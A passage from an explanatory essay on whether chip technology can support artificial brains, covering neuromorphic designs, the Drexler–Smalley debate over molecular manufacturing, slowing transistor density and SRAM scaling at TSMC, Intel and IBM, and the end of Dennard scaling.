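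The wiring part of the gap has grown since then. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, estimates that moving data accounted for a loss of more than a factor of 1,000 in general-purpose computers built in 2010, and thinks it may be slightly better now. This energy goes into the wires between transistors, so making the transistors smaller can't recover it.

### Neurons that tolerate bad transistors

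Mead estimates that an analogue chip running an already trained network could use 10,000 times less power than a digital one of about the same area, but he also explains why shrinking the transistors makes such chips harder to design. Fewer electrons carry each signal, so random differences between transistors become a larger part of it. Manufacturers have also spent decades tuning their processes for digital circuits. Errors build up from one analogue stage to the next, whereas a digital circuit restores each signal to a clean 1 or 0. Engineers have tried analogue networks only at small scale.

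Boahen, now at Stanford, thinks the brain has already solved the problem of unreliable parts. *As Moore's law nears its physical limits*, by Collins, describes the plan for brain-like computers that Boahen published in 2017. As transistors shrink, the path for electrons narrows to a single lane, and Boahen expected about 4% of the smallest transistors to fail. Neurons are unreliable too, but they add up many inputs in analogue form and send only all-or-nothing spikes. Boahen's circuits do the same, so a few failed transistors do little harm.

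Boahen estimated that TrueNorth, IBM's fully digital neuromorphic chip, was 20 times less efficient than his own machine, Neurogrid, would have been with the same 28 nm transistors. He designed Neurogrid, and the 28 nm version didn't exist, so his estimate shouldn't carry much weight. He expected such chips to go into implants and drones, not to replace ordinary computers.

By 2022 Boahen was more worried about wires. Huckins explains in *Brains could help solve a fundamental problem in computer engineering* that stacking transistors shortens the wires, but a stack can't get rid of its heat. Boahen proposes sending fewer signals that each carry more information. He modelled a stretch of dendrite, one of the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, which responds only when particular neurons fire in a particular order. With ten possible neurons at each of three positions, one response can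 pick out any of 1,000 sequences, while three binary signals can pick out only eight. Boahen accepts that building this in silicon might take decades.

A more recent review puts even less emphasis on transistor size. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) define scale as the ability to handle complex real-world tasks at the size, speed and energy those tasks require. The features they consider essential include sparse activity, hierarchy, connections that can change, and communication without a central clock. They think counting neurons, the field's usual measure of progress, misses much of what makes these machines distinctive.

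Smaller transistors would not remove the obstacles they describe. Programs written for one neuromorphic chip often don't work on another, engineers lack agreed benchmarks, and nobody has a mathematical proof of an advantage like the one that attracts money to quantum computing. They also ask whether neurons and synapses are the right units to build from. They concede that ordinary engineering could reach the same efficiencies without copying biology, but they think copying is quicker.

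The designers' argument is quite favorable to artificial brains. If Mead is right, large savings will still be possible after transistors stop shrinking. But these are mainly savings of energy, and they will come from new designs, which don't arrive on a regular schedule.

### More chips instead of smaller ones

Size may be the wrong thing to measure, because a machine could do as much computing as a brain and still fill a building. Its total computing is the computing done by each chip multiplied by the number of chips, and the number of chips depends on their price and how much people will spend on them.

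Mead's history of AI since 1989 supports this, although he tells it mainly to show how software and brain-like hardware are converging. In 2012 a software neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its makers had trained it on two graphics chips sold for ordinary computers. According to Mead, AI researchers concluded that progress would come from more data and more computing. Companies began to fill data centres with clusters of graphics chips.

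Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres. They designed a special chip instead, and reported that it performed 30 to 80 times more operations per unit of energy than processors and graphics chips of the same manufacturing generation. That gain came from arranging the circuits better, not from smaller transistors.

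Another company, Cerebras, made its chip bigger. Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into hundreds of chips, but Cerebras uses nearly the whole wafer as a single chip, 215 mm on a side. In 1990 Mead wrote that every attempt at a digital chip this large had failed because of defects and heat, and he expected analogue circuits to succeed. Cerebras's chip is digital and works, but it draws 20 kilowatts and needs water cooling.

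Size still affects cost. According to Slashdot's *We're Not Prepared For the End of Moore's Law*, which reposts an article from MIT Technology Review, Gordon Moore's original argument was economic: the more components engineers put on a chip, the cheaper each one became. The graphics chips that trained AlexNet were affordable partly because of decades of shrinking. Spreading work across many chips also has drawbacks. Mead estimates that sending a signal off a chip takes at least 100 times as long as keeping it on the chip, and 1,000 times the energy.

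Size matters most for speed. Suppose a signal must cross an artificial brain in the time the machine takes to reproduce one millisecond of brain activity. With a speed-up of 1,000, that time is a microsecond. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so the machine could fill a large building. With a speed-up of a million, the time is a nanosecond, in which light travels only 30 centimetres. Buying more chips could therefore produce brain-equivalent hardware without further shrinking, but not Drexler's millionfold speed-up, which needs a brain's worth of parts in a very small space. That is why he turned to molecular manufacturing.

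### Can machines build things atom by atom?

The best-known critic of molecular manufacturing was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he argued that we would never see Drexler's tiny robots. His first main objection was that a machine that controlled every atom in a reaction would need many fingers, which would be too fat to fit in the space. His second was that the fingers would be too sticky, because an atom might bond to one and not come off.

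*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents the exchange of letters that followed. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours while the molecules reacted. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in cells, also work without fingers.

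Smalley objected that enzymes work in water and can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. If Drexler had a way to do equally precise chemistry without water, Smalley said, he should explain it. Drexler answered that his factories would use conveyors and positioning arms instead of enzymes. Holding molecules in place, he said, would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He added that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond, and that positioning would extend the reactions they use. He expected each arm, given suitable molecules, to perform around a million reactions a second, as reliably as computer circuits switch.

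In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He thought very few reactions would work reliably. This is a better objection than the one about fingers, because it is a claim about chemistry that experiments can test. Drexler had answered the fingers objection, which was against something he hadn't proposed, but calculations alone couldn't show how many reactions would work reliably.

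Some experiments have since favoured Drexler. The physicist Richard Jones took a middle position in Soft Machines' *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*. He described an experiment in which researchers used the extremely fine tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bring molecules together and make them bond. Jones suspected that Smalley's argument would have ruled this out. But the experiment took place at 20 degrees above absolute zero, and positioning the molecules was not enough to make them bond, so the researchers also had to add and remove electrons through the tip.

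In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), researchers at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa report adding carbon atoms to chosen places on a clean silicon crystal and removing silicon atoms from it, using specially made molecules as tools. They made several carbon and silicon structures that nobody had reported before. This is direct evidence that mechanical positioning can control at least some of the reactions Drexler needs, on the kind of material that Smalley said enzymes could never make.

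It is still a long way from a factory. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, from a newsletter for supporters of cryonics, argues that Drexler never denied the need for many different reactions, error correction and automation. That is fair to Drexler, but nobody has built those parts. Ventura's *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026) is sympathetic to Drexler but still calls the molecular factory a long-term goal.

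Drexler allowed 0.3 cubic centimetres for the nanocomputers in his artificial brain, and a solid diamond of that size contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. One arm placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build it. A trillion arms could do it in 14 hours, but they would have to be built first. Drexler's plan is for factories to build more factories, and the experiments of 2026 did not test whether they can.

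## Is circuit density still rising?

Until someone builds a molecular factory, artificial brains can only get denser as fast as chips do. Chipmakers still fit more circuitry into each square millimetre with every generation, but the gains are much smaller than before. They are also uneven, because logic circuits kept shrinking for several years while SRAM hardly shrank.

### Moore's forecasts and the transistor count

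In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that transistor density would double every year. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years, as IBM's *What is a nanostack?* recounts. Moore's Law usually refers to the 1975 forecast.

These processors give an idea of what happened next. The last column divides the number of transistors by the area of the chip.

| Year | Processor | Transistors | Transistors per mm² |
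|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | about 190 |
| 1989 | Intel 486 | 1.2 million | about 7,000 |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | about 190,000 |
| 2006 | Intel Core 2 Duo | 291 million | about 2 million |
| 2020 | Apple M1 | 16 billion | about 130 million |

From the 4004 to the M1, density rose about 700,000-fold in 49 years, doubling every two and a half years. The number of transistors per chip doubled slightly faster because the chips also got bigger.

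Transistor counts still roughly follow Moore's Law. Doubling every two years from the 4004 gives about 440 billion transistors for 2026, and Nvidia's Rubin, an AI processor of that year, has 336 billion. But Rubin spreads them over two large pieces of silicon in one package. Cerebras's wafer-sized chip uses much more silicon. It has four trillion transistors, according to TSMC (2025), the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips for Apple, Nvidia and many others. The chip is a square 215 mm on a side, so it has only about 87 million transistors per square millimetre, a third fewer than the M1.

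A rising count therefore doesn't show that density is rising, and density is what a very fast artificial brain needs.

### How gates, wires and layout set the density

Engineers lay out logic in rows of small standard blocks called cells. A cell's width is a multiple of the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next. Its height is a multiple of the wire pitch, the distance between neighbouring wires, because the wires run along the row.

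Suppose a four-transistor logic cell is three gate pitches wide and six wire pitches high. IEEE projects a gate pitch of about 45 nm and a wire pitch of about 20 nm for a "2 nm" chip, so the cell would measure 135 by 120 nm. That gives a density of about 247 million transistors per square millimetre. A real chip has a lower density because it also contains larger cells, memory and gaps.

Now suppose designers can connect the same circuit using only five wire pitches of height. The density rises by 20%, to 296 million, although the gates and wires are no closer together. Chipmakers get a good part of their progress this way, by adjusting the layout and the manufacturing process to suit each other.

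Node labels stopped matching any of these dimensions in the 1990s, and the gap keeps growing. TSMC calls its current process N2, for 2 nm, and its 2028 process A14, for 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nm. Under the old rule, going from 2 to 1.4 would mean that every length shrank by 30% and density doubled. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025) reports that A14's logic density is 1.23 times that of N2, equivalent to shrinking every length by about 10%.

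### What TSMC sells and what it plans

In July 2026, N2 was still TSMC's newest process in mass production, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026). LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, quotes a TSMC vice president as saying that N2 has more than 1.15 times the chip density of the previous node. The vice president calls this "a full node benefit", though the phrase once meant a doubling of density.

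TSMC's next process, A16, is close to being a product. VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* puts its density 8 to 10% above that of N2P, an improved N2. The main change is that TSMC moves the power wires to the back of the silicon, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that volume production has slipped to 2027, although TSMC says the process is ready and the timing depends on customers. In late November, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 predicted in *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) that volume production would start around the end of 2026 and that the first chips would follow about a year later.

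A14 and the processes after it are still plans. A13, due in 2029, is A14 with every length reduced by about 3%, which cuts a chip's area by about 6%. TSMC has not given density figures for A12, also due in 2029. N2U, another version of N2, improves logic density by just 2 to 3%.

TSMC's "chip density" describes an imaginary chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits. For A14 it rises 1.2 times, a little less than for logic alone. If those percentages are shares of the area, and SRAM improves by the 1.28 times that TSMC has announced, the analogue part gets only about 4% denser. Because the published figures are rounded, the analogue gain could be anywhere from zero to 8%, but that is still much less than the gain for logic, so designers of analogue neurons can't expect the full 1.2 times.

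If density grows by a factor *g* in *t* years, it doubles every *t* × ln 2 / ln *g* years. For A14, *g* is 1.2 and *t* is the three years from 2025, when N2 production started, so the doubling time is 3 × 0.693 / 0.182, or about 11 years.

| Step | Density gain | Years | Implied doubling time | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3E to N2 | 1.15 | 2 | 10 years | Product |
| N2P to A16 | 1.08 to 1.10 | – | – | About to enter volume production |
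| N2 to A14 | 1.2 | 3 | 11 years | Plan for 2028 |
| A14 to A13 | 1.06 | 1 | 12 years | Plan for 2029 |
| IBM's 2021 chip to its 2026 chip | nearly 2 | 5 | just over 5 years | Laboratory demonstration |

I have left A16 without a doubling time because it is a variant of the 2 nm family with a different power supply.

 

According to LaPedus, chipmakers used to introduce a new process every 18 to 24 months and now take 24 to 36. Each new process also increases density less than before. If density had kept doubling every generation at the old pace, chips would have become roughly three or four times as dense in the three years from N2 to A14.

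### SRAM stopped shrinking, and may be about to start again

SRAM gives a cleaner measure of progress than logic does because each cell stores one bit and is identical to its neighbours, and chipmakers publish the cell's area. SRAM also matters a great deal for large chips. The 44 gigabytes of SRAM on Cerebras's chip use about 2.1 trillion of its four trillion transistors, at six transistors per bit.

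Memory cells have shrunk little since 2020. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the cell in N3E, a version of TSMC's 3 nm process, had an area of 0.021 square micrometres, the same as in the 5 nm process, N5. Logic was still shrinking at roughly its historical rate. The first version of the 3 nm process had a slightly smaller memory cell, at 0.0199 square micrometres.

TSMC's N2 raised SRAM density by 10% without shrinking the cell. The research summary in TSMC's *Memory* gives the N2 cell as 0.021 square micrometres, no smaller than in N5, and the density as 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported about the same density, but its cell size of about 0.0175 square micrometres was apparently wrong.

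The gain in density came from the circuits around the memory cells. Cells sit in columns, and all the cells in a column share a wire called a bitline, with circuits for reading and writing attached to it. While one cell is being read, the others leak a little current onto the bitline, and if there are too many of them, the leakage hides the signal. With the older transistors, this limited a bitline to 256 cells. The new nanosheet transistors have a gate that surrounds the channel and a higher ratio of "on" current to "off" current, so 512 cells can share a bitline, and the same number of cells needs fewer reading and writing circuits. The longer bitline is harder to drive, so TSMC had to add circuits at its far end.

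Covering more of the surface with cells can raise density only so far. If cells of 0.021 square micrometres covered the whole surface, there would be 47.6 million per square millimetre. At 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, they already cover about 80% of it, up from about 73% in the previous generation.

IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) reports that the densest SRAM in Intel's 18A process has the same cell size and density as TSMC's. Intel's cell was 12% smaller than its version with older transistors, but this only brought it to the size TSMC had already reached with N5.

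A14 seems to bring a real reduction in cell size for TSMC too. The company has announced 48 megabits per square millimetre, slightly more than the old cell could provide even if cells covered the whole chip, so the cell has to shrink. IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) reports that it will be smaller than 0.017 square micrometres, according to a paper that TSMC will present on 12 December 2026. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* calculates that this is a cut of more than 19%. At 0.017 square micrometres, cells would cover about 82% of the area, much as they do in N2, so the announced density and the reported cell size are consistent.

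The rate of SRAM improvement depends on the period measured. From N2 to A14, density rises by a factor of 1.26 in three years, which implies a doubling time of nine years. But between 2020 and 2028, the area of an SRAM cell is expected to shrink from 0.021 to about 0.017 µm², and at that rate density would double every 26 years. The longer period seems the better guide, since one good generation after a long stall may mostly be making up for lost progress. A14 also has yet to reach production.

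### IBM's two layers of transistors

In June 2026, IBM announced a "0.7 nm" research chip with nearly 100 billion transistors, packed almost twice as densely as those on the "2 nm" chip it showed in 2021 (IBM, 2026). If the fingernail-sized chip has an area of about 150 square millimetres, it holds close to 670 million transistors per square millimetre.

IBM calls the design a nanostack. Ordinary logic pairs n-type transistors, which carry current as moving electrons, with p-type transistors, which carry it as moving "holes", places where electrons are missing. Chipmakers normally build the two types side by side, with a gap between them because they need different materials. IBM instead makes them in separate layers, so that each type can use the material that suits it, and bonds one layer on top of the other with the upper transistors offset from the lower ones.

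Some of the gain comes from smaller dimensions. IBM says the tightest wires have a pitch below 18 nm. If the 2021 chip had a wire pitch of 20 nm, as IEEE projects for that node, closer wires would multiply density by only about 1.1. Most of the remaining factor, around 1.7 or 1.8, would have to come from stacking and the layouts it allows. IBM turned to stacking because "we are running out of tricks" to put transistors closer together, says Nelson Felix, who works on the technology.

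SRAM gains less than logic. IBM reports "40 percent scaling", which could mean that each cell takes up 40% less area, making memory 1.67 times as dense, or that 40% more memory fits in the same area, making it 1.4 times as dense. IBM's explainer describes the result as 40% greater on-chip memory, so 1.4 is probably the safer reading.

IBM has shown that the structure can work, but a finished processor is a long way off. It bonded the layers and made a working inverter, a pair of transistors that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The Next Web's *IBM says it has built the first sub-1nm chip technology* (2026) points out that IBM sold its manufacturing business in 2014, so another company would have to make the chips. IBM expects production in 2031 at the earliest. Its five-year doubling time compares one demonstration with another, so it doesn't measure how fast density is rising in chips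 that people can buy.

### How far stacking can go

Other chipmakers have also added a second layer of transistors, but the spacing between gates is roughly the same as in unstacked chips. TSMC's first stacked transistors had a gate pitch, or distance between gates, of 48 nm, according to SemiWiki. At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, Intel presented stacked inverters with a pitch of 45 nm, and Samsung reached 42 nm. IEEE's projection for unstacked "2 nm" chips is also about 45 nm.

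A second layer can at best double the density. The next doubling takes four layers, and the one after that takes eight. Each new layer also adds manufacturing steps, whereas a smaller transistor used to take roughly as many steps to make as the larger one it replaced. According to IBM, the work still to be done includes flatter and better-aligned wafers, new design software, and bonding materials that let heat out.

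Memory chips can have many layers when their structure is simple enough. Kioxia and Sandisk have bonded two arrays of flash memory, the kind that keeps data without power, each with 218 layers of cells, and they hope to go beyond 1,000 layers. Samsung's experimental stack of DRAM, the usual main memory of a computer, has 16 tiers. Flash makers can add layers cheaply because they etch holes through a whole stack at once and form a cell wherever a hole crosses a layer. Nobody has an equally cheap method for logic, in which each layer has its own complicated pattern.

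Chipmakers can also stack finished chips. Since 2022 AMD has sold processors with a separate piece of SRAM bonded on top. But the connections between stacked chips are far apart compared with the transistors. A14 will support bonds 4.5 micrometres apart, or about 49,000 per square millimetre, while each layer has hundreds of millions of transistors in the same area. Stacking puts more circuitry in a given volume, but it doesn't connect that circuitry nearly as densely as the brain connects its neurons in three dimensions.

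### Roadmaps and the price of a transistor

The industry expects circuit density to keep rising for years. Imec's roadmap continues to 2038, and IBM expects nanostacks to keep logic improving until 2040. *Dr. Y.J. Mii on TSMC Technology Leadership in 2026* (Nenni, 2026) describes stacked transistors as TSMC's next step after nanosheets, with research under way on channels made from materials a few atoms thick. Imec has made transistors with such channels using industrial equipment, but their contacts are at least 50 nm apart, so they are not yet denser than silicon ones. All of these are research programmes, and their target dates may be missed, as happened with the 10 GHz processor in Markov's example.

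Cost may slow the rise in circuit density before physics does. The cost of a transistor is the price of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new process fits 20% more transistors on a wafer and the wafer costs 20% more, each transistor costs the same. This could easily happen, since IT之家 reports that wafer prices may rise by up to 20% in 2027, a year before A14 offers its 20% gain in density. The most advanced chips can need more than 1,000 manufacturing steps, and LaPedus notes that each new process gives less benefit for its price.

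IBM and TSMC disagree about the need for one of the largest costs, high-NA EUV machines, which print finer patterns than current equipment. IBM considers them essential for its stacked chips, because printing wires 16 nm apart with older machines takes several rounds of patterning and causes more defects. TSMC plans to do without them until at least 2029, and its deputy chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, calls them "very, very expensive". If TSMC is right, it can keep costs down for a few more years, but its modest projected density gains are already based on doing without the machines.

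The doubling time matters for artificial brains because small differences in it compound. If density doubled every 2.7 years, Kurzweil's figure, chips would be about 170 times denser in twenty years. They would be 16 times denser if it doubled every five years, as in IBM's laboratory, and only about 3.4 times denser at TSMC's planned pace. At TSMC's pace, a thousandfold increase would take more than a century.

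## Does shrinking still make circuits faster?

Smaller transistors are still faster, but each new manufacturing process now speeds them up by about 10 to 15%, down from 40%. Growth in clock rates has slowed even more sharply, and they have risen by only about half since 2004. Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors after they could no longer lower the voltage in proportion, and from then on, running chips faster also made them hotter.

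### Dennard's rule

The expectation that smaller circuits would be faster had a good basis in physics. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide every length in a transistor by some factor *k*, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate, and divide the voltages by *k* as well. The engineers also have to multiply the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by *k*. The rest follows line by line:

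| Quantity | Reason | Change | If *k* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance, C | Gate area falls by *k*², insulator thickness by *k* | ÷ *k* | 0.71 |
| Current, I | Thinner insulator raises it by *k*, lower voltage cuts it by *k*² | ÷ *k* | 0.71 |
| Switching delay, CV/I | C, V and I each fall by *k* | ÷ *k* | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor, VI | V and I each fall by *k* | ÷ *k*² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per unit area | Length and width each fall by *k* | × *k*² | 1.96 |
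| Power per unit area | *k*² more transistors, each using *k*² less power | none | 1 |

Each traditional process generation shrank a transistor's dimensions by a factor of 1.4. Chipmakers could then fit twice as many transistors in the same area, each 40% faster, without making the chip hotter. Borkar and Chien (2011), in *The Future of Microprocessors*, call this "almost too good to be true".

Dennard's group tested the rule with a *k* of 5. They made large transistors with insulators 100 nm thick and channels five micrometres long, and small ones with insulators 20 nm thick and channels one micrometre long. When they divided the small transistors' voltage and current scales by five, the measured curves looked very similar to those of the large ones. The main discrepancy was that electrons moved about 10% less easily through the more heavily doped silicon.

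Kurzweil's explanation, that electrons have less distance to travel, is right for transistors that follow this rule. Length and voltage fall by the same factor, so the electric field and the electrons' velocity stay the same, and the electrons cross a channel *k* times shorter in 1/*k* of the time. But clock rates rose much faster than transistors shrank.

### Clock rates from 1971 to 2026

Intel's first microprocessor ran at up to 740 kHz in 1971, according to *CPU DB*, an analysis of 790 processors by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. By 2004 the fastest desktop chips ran at nearly 4 GHz, about 5,000 times faster, which amounts to a doubling every 2.7 years.

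AMD's desktop chips have had a top clock rate of 5.7 GHz since 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*. The 6 GHz in the title comes from a one-line leak about an unreleased AMD chip. If clock rates had kept doubling every 2.7 years after 2004, they would have passed 1,000 GHz by 2026.

Even before 2004, faster transistors were only part of the reason clock rates rose. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that processors in the early 2010s would have run at about 500 MHz if clock rates had increased only as much as the speed of logic gates. Engineers got the rest of the increase by dividing the processor into stages, like those of an assembly line, so that a signal had to pass through fewer gates in each clock step. The Intel 386 of 1985 had two stages, and a late version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30.

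The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) measures the length of a clock step in a standard unit, the time one simple gate takes to drive four copies of itself. A step lasted 60 to 90 of these units at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 in 2003–2004. Engineers could not repeat a cut of that size, because a step needs time for at least a few gates to switch. Chips have since gone back to doing more work per step, which uses less energy.

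This probably explains part of the factor of 20 in Kurzweil's numbers that shorter distances don't explain. It also means that clock rates exaggerate how much faster processors became, because a processor that does a quarter of the work in each step needs four times as many steps per second to do the same work in the same time.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard's rule requires a lower voltage every generation, but chipmakers never followed it exactly. They kept the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, mainly so that new chips would work with old ones. Then they lowered it, but more slowly than they shrank the transistors. By the "90 nm" generation it had reached 1 to 1.2 volts. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) found that lowering it further at that point would increase the total power needed for a given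 speed. Twenty years later it is still not much lower. Intel used 0.75 volts when it compared two of its newest processes for the 2026 VLSI Symposium.

The obstacle is leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor when it is off. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, and the threshold voltage is roughly the gate voltage needed to remove that barrier. Heat gives the electrons a range of energies, so a few always have enough to get over. The number that do falls exponentially as the barrier rises:

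leakage ∝ exp(−V_th / (α · kT/q))

Here V_th is the threshold voltage, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (not Dennard's scaling factor), and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature, kT/q is about 26 millivolts. The factor α describes how well the gate controls the barrier, where 1 is perfect control. Because e^2.3 is about 10, leakage rises tenfold each time engineers cut the threshold by about 60 millivolts (2.3 × 26).

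That is the best case. The National Research Council gives α as about 1.3, which raises the figure to 78 millivolts at room temperature and closer to 100 on a hot chip. IBM's experimental stacked transistors of 2026 achieve about 70, so better transistor designs can lower it only slightly further.

Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, and leakage hardly mattered. The Council gives a leakage of one microampere per micrometre of transistor width at zero threshold, falling tenfold for every 100 millivolts added. At that rate, a billion switched-off transistors, each 0.1 micrometres wide and with a one-volt supply, would leak about a microwatt in total at a threshold of 800 millivolts. They would leak one watt at 200 millivolts, ten watts at 100 millivolts and 100 watts at zero. The Council puts the limit for cooling a processor with air at about 130 watts.

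Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold would slow the chip, because the current that makes a transistor fast depends on how far the supply is above the threshold. Engineers therefore deliberately accept some leakage in exchange for speed. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, calculate that a chip uses the least power for a given speed when leakage is about 30% of the power spent on switching.

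The limit depends on temperature, so cooling the chip would help. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about 77 degrees above absolute zero, a change of 15 millivolts would in theory change the leakage tenfold. The Council judged that cooling would usually cost far more than it was worth, though it might be worthwhile in a large computing centre. Cooling might therefore partly solve the problem for an artificial brain that filled a data centre, but probably not for a small, cheap one.

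Replacing silicon doesn't remove the limit either. Many of the proposed successors, including ordinary transistors made from Kurzweil's carbon nanotubes, also work by controlling a flow of electrons over a barrier. Nanotubes might carry current better than silicon, but their leakage would follow the same exponential.

Dennard's group warned in 1974 that this part of a transistor's behaviour "does not scale as desired". According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi set out guidelines in a 1995 paper for shrinking transistors up to 2004, and concluded that leakage would not be much of a problem until then. These experts identified the right limit and were about right on when it would start to cause problems, unlike the experts in Moravec's examples, who wrongly predicted the end of progress.

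### The same calculation at a fixed voltage

The power used per unit area is the number of gates in that area, times the capacitance of each, times the clock rate, times the square of the voltage. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) writes out Dennard's rule in this form:

*k*² × (1/*k*) × *k* × (1/*k*)² = 1

If the voltage stays the same, the last term becomes 1:

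*k*² × (1/*k*) × *k* × 1 = *k*²

For a *k* of 1.4, heat per unit area doubles every generation and is about 30 times higher after five. Dennard and colleagues derived the same *k*² growth in 2006, assuming circuits still become *k* times faster. At a fixed voltage, the simple formula for a transistor's current predicts that delay falls by a factor of *k*². If clock speed rose to match, heat per unit area would grow as *k*³. In very short channels, strong electric fields and stray resistance prevent most of that extra speed.

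The history of real processors is a reasonable check on the formula. Danowitz and colleagues report that from the 386 to the Pentium 4, features became 16 times smaller, the voltage fell about fourfold, and the clock rate rose 200-fold. For these changes, the formula predicts 200 times as much heat per unit area. The actual increase was about 32-fold, because engineers had also learned to save power, for example by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. Those savings had stopped growing by about 2012.

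Once the voltage is fixed, a chipmaker has to choose between a faster clock and a cooler chip. The table shows the effect of one generation of shrinking, with *k* = 1.4 and every gate as busy as before. The last column is the number of gates times the clock rate, a rough measure of the work done in a given area.

| Choice | Clock rate | Heat per unit area | Work per unit area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the voltage, as Dennard's rule requires | × 1.4 | × 1 | × 2.7 |
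| Fixed voltage, faster clock | × 1.4 | × 2 | × 2.7 |
| Fixed voltage, same clock | × 1 | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| Fixed voltage, same heat | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1.4 |

The last row describes a chip that is already as hot as its cooling allows. If its designers filled the space freed by shrinking with equally active gates, the chip would have to run 30% slower. It would still do 40% more work in total, because it would have twice as many gates.

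Transistor density has kept rising in the two decades since Dennard's rule failed, because designers stopped raising clock speeds and left more of the chip idle or used it for memory. Borkar and Chien estimate that a 100-square-millimetre chip at the "45 nm" node would use almost 90 watts if it were all logic, and less than 10 watts if it were all memory. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard's rule, chips would eventually have melted, so chipmakers could not have kept adding transistors for decades. That is true only of chips whose clocks keep getting faster.

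### Wires do not speed up with transistors

Dennard's group saw in 1974 that wires would be a problem too. The resistance of a wire is proportional to its length divided by its cross-section. When a circuit shrinks by a factor of *k*, each wire becomes *k* times shorter, but its cross-section becomes *k*² times smaller, so its resistance rises by a factor of *k*. Its capacitance falls by the same factor. The time a signal takes to travel along the wire depends on resistance times capacitance, so it stays the same.

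Under Dennard's rule, the transistors at each end of the wire have become *k* times faster. After five generations with *k* = 1.4, they would be more than five times faster, but the wire would be no faster.

A wire that crosses the whole chip does worse, because the chip stays the same size. If engineers make the wire thinner along with everything else, its resistance rises by *k*² while its length and capacitance don't change, so the delay doubles every generation. They avoid this by using thicker wires for long distances and by adding gates that boost the signal, but these take up space and use energy. They also add more layers of wiring, as an article in ACM Queue notes.

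Copper also conducts less well in very narrow wires, which these calculations leave out. An electron in copper travels about 40 nm on average before it hits something. In a wire narrower than that, it often hits the sides first, which raises the resistance further. This effect now matters a lot because the narrowest wires on a "2 nm" chip are only about 10 nm wide.

In an artificial brain, faster transistors therefore help most with the work inside a neuron and less with sending spikes to other neurons, especially distant ones.

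### What a new process buys now

TSMC describes the gain from each process as either more speed at the same power or less power at the same speed. A designer can also choose some of each.

| Step | More speed at equal power | Or less power at equal speed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3E to N2 | 10 to 15% | 25 to 30% | Product |
| N2P to A16 | 8 to 10% | 15 to 20% | About to enter volume production |
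| N2P to N2U | about 4% | about 10% | Plan for 2028 |
| N2 to A14 | 10 to 15% | 25 to 30% | Plan for 2028 |

The A14 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that test circuits had reached close to 90% of the intended performance, so they have not yet achieved the full gain. IT之家 reports a gain of up to 14% over N2P, which many customers will be using when A14 arrives. Intel's gains are similar, with its 18A-P process running 9% faster than 18A at equal power, according to the VLSI Symposium.

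"Equal power" means equal power for the same number of transistors, and A14 fits those transistors into less space. If a circuit runs 15% faster on the same power but is 1.2 times as dense, it produces 20% more heat per square millimetre. Under Dennard's rule, circuits ran 40% faster with no extra heat per square millimetre, so the real decline is larger than the drop from 40% to 15%.

By TSMC's own comparison, A14 is about 1.8 times as fast at equal power as N7, which went into production in 2018. A14 is four full generations after N7 (N5, N3, N2 and A14), so the average gain is about 16% per generation. At 40% per generation, the total would have been about 3.8 times. A gain of 1.8 times in ten years means that speed doubles every 12 years, about as slowly as density at TSMC.

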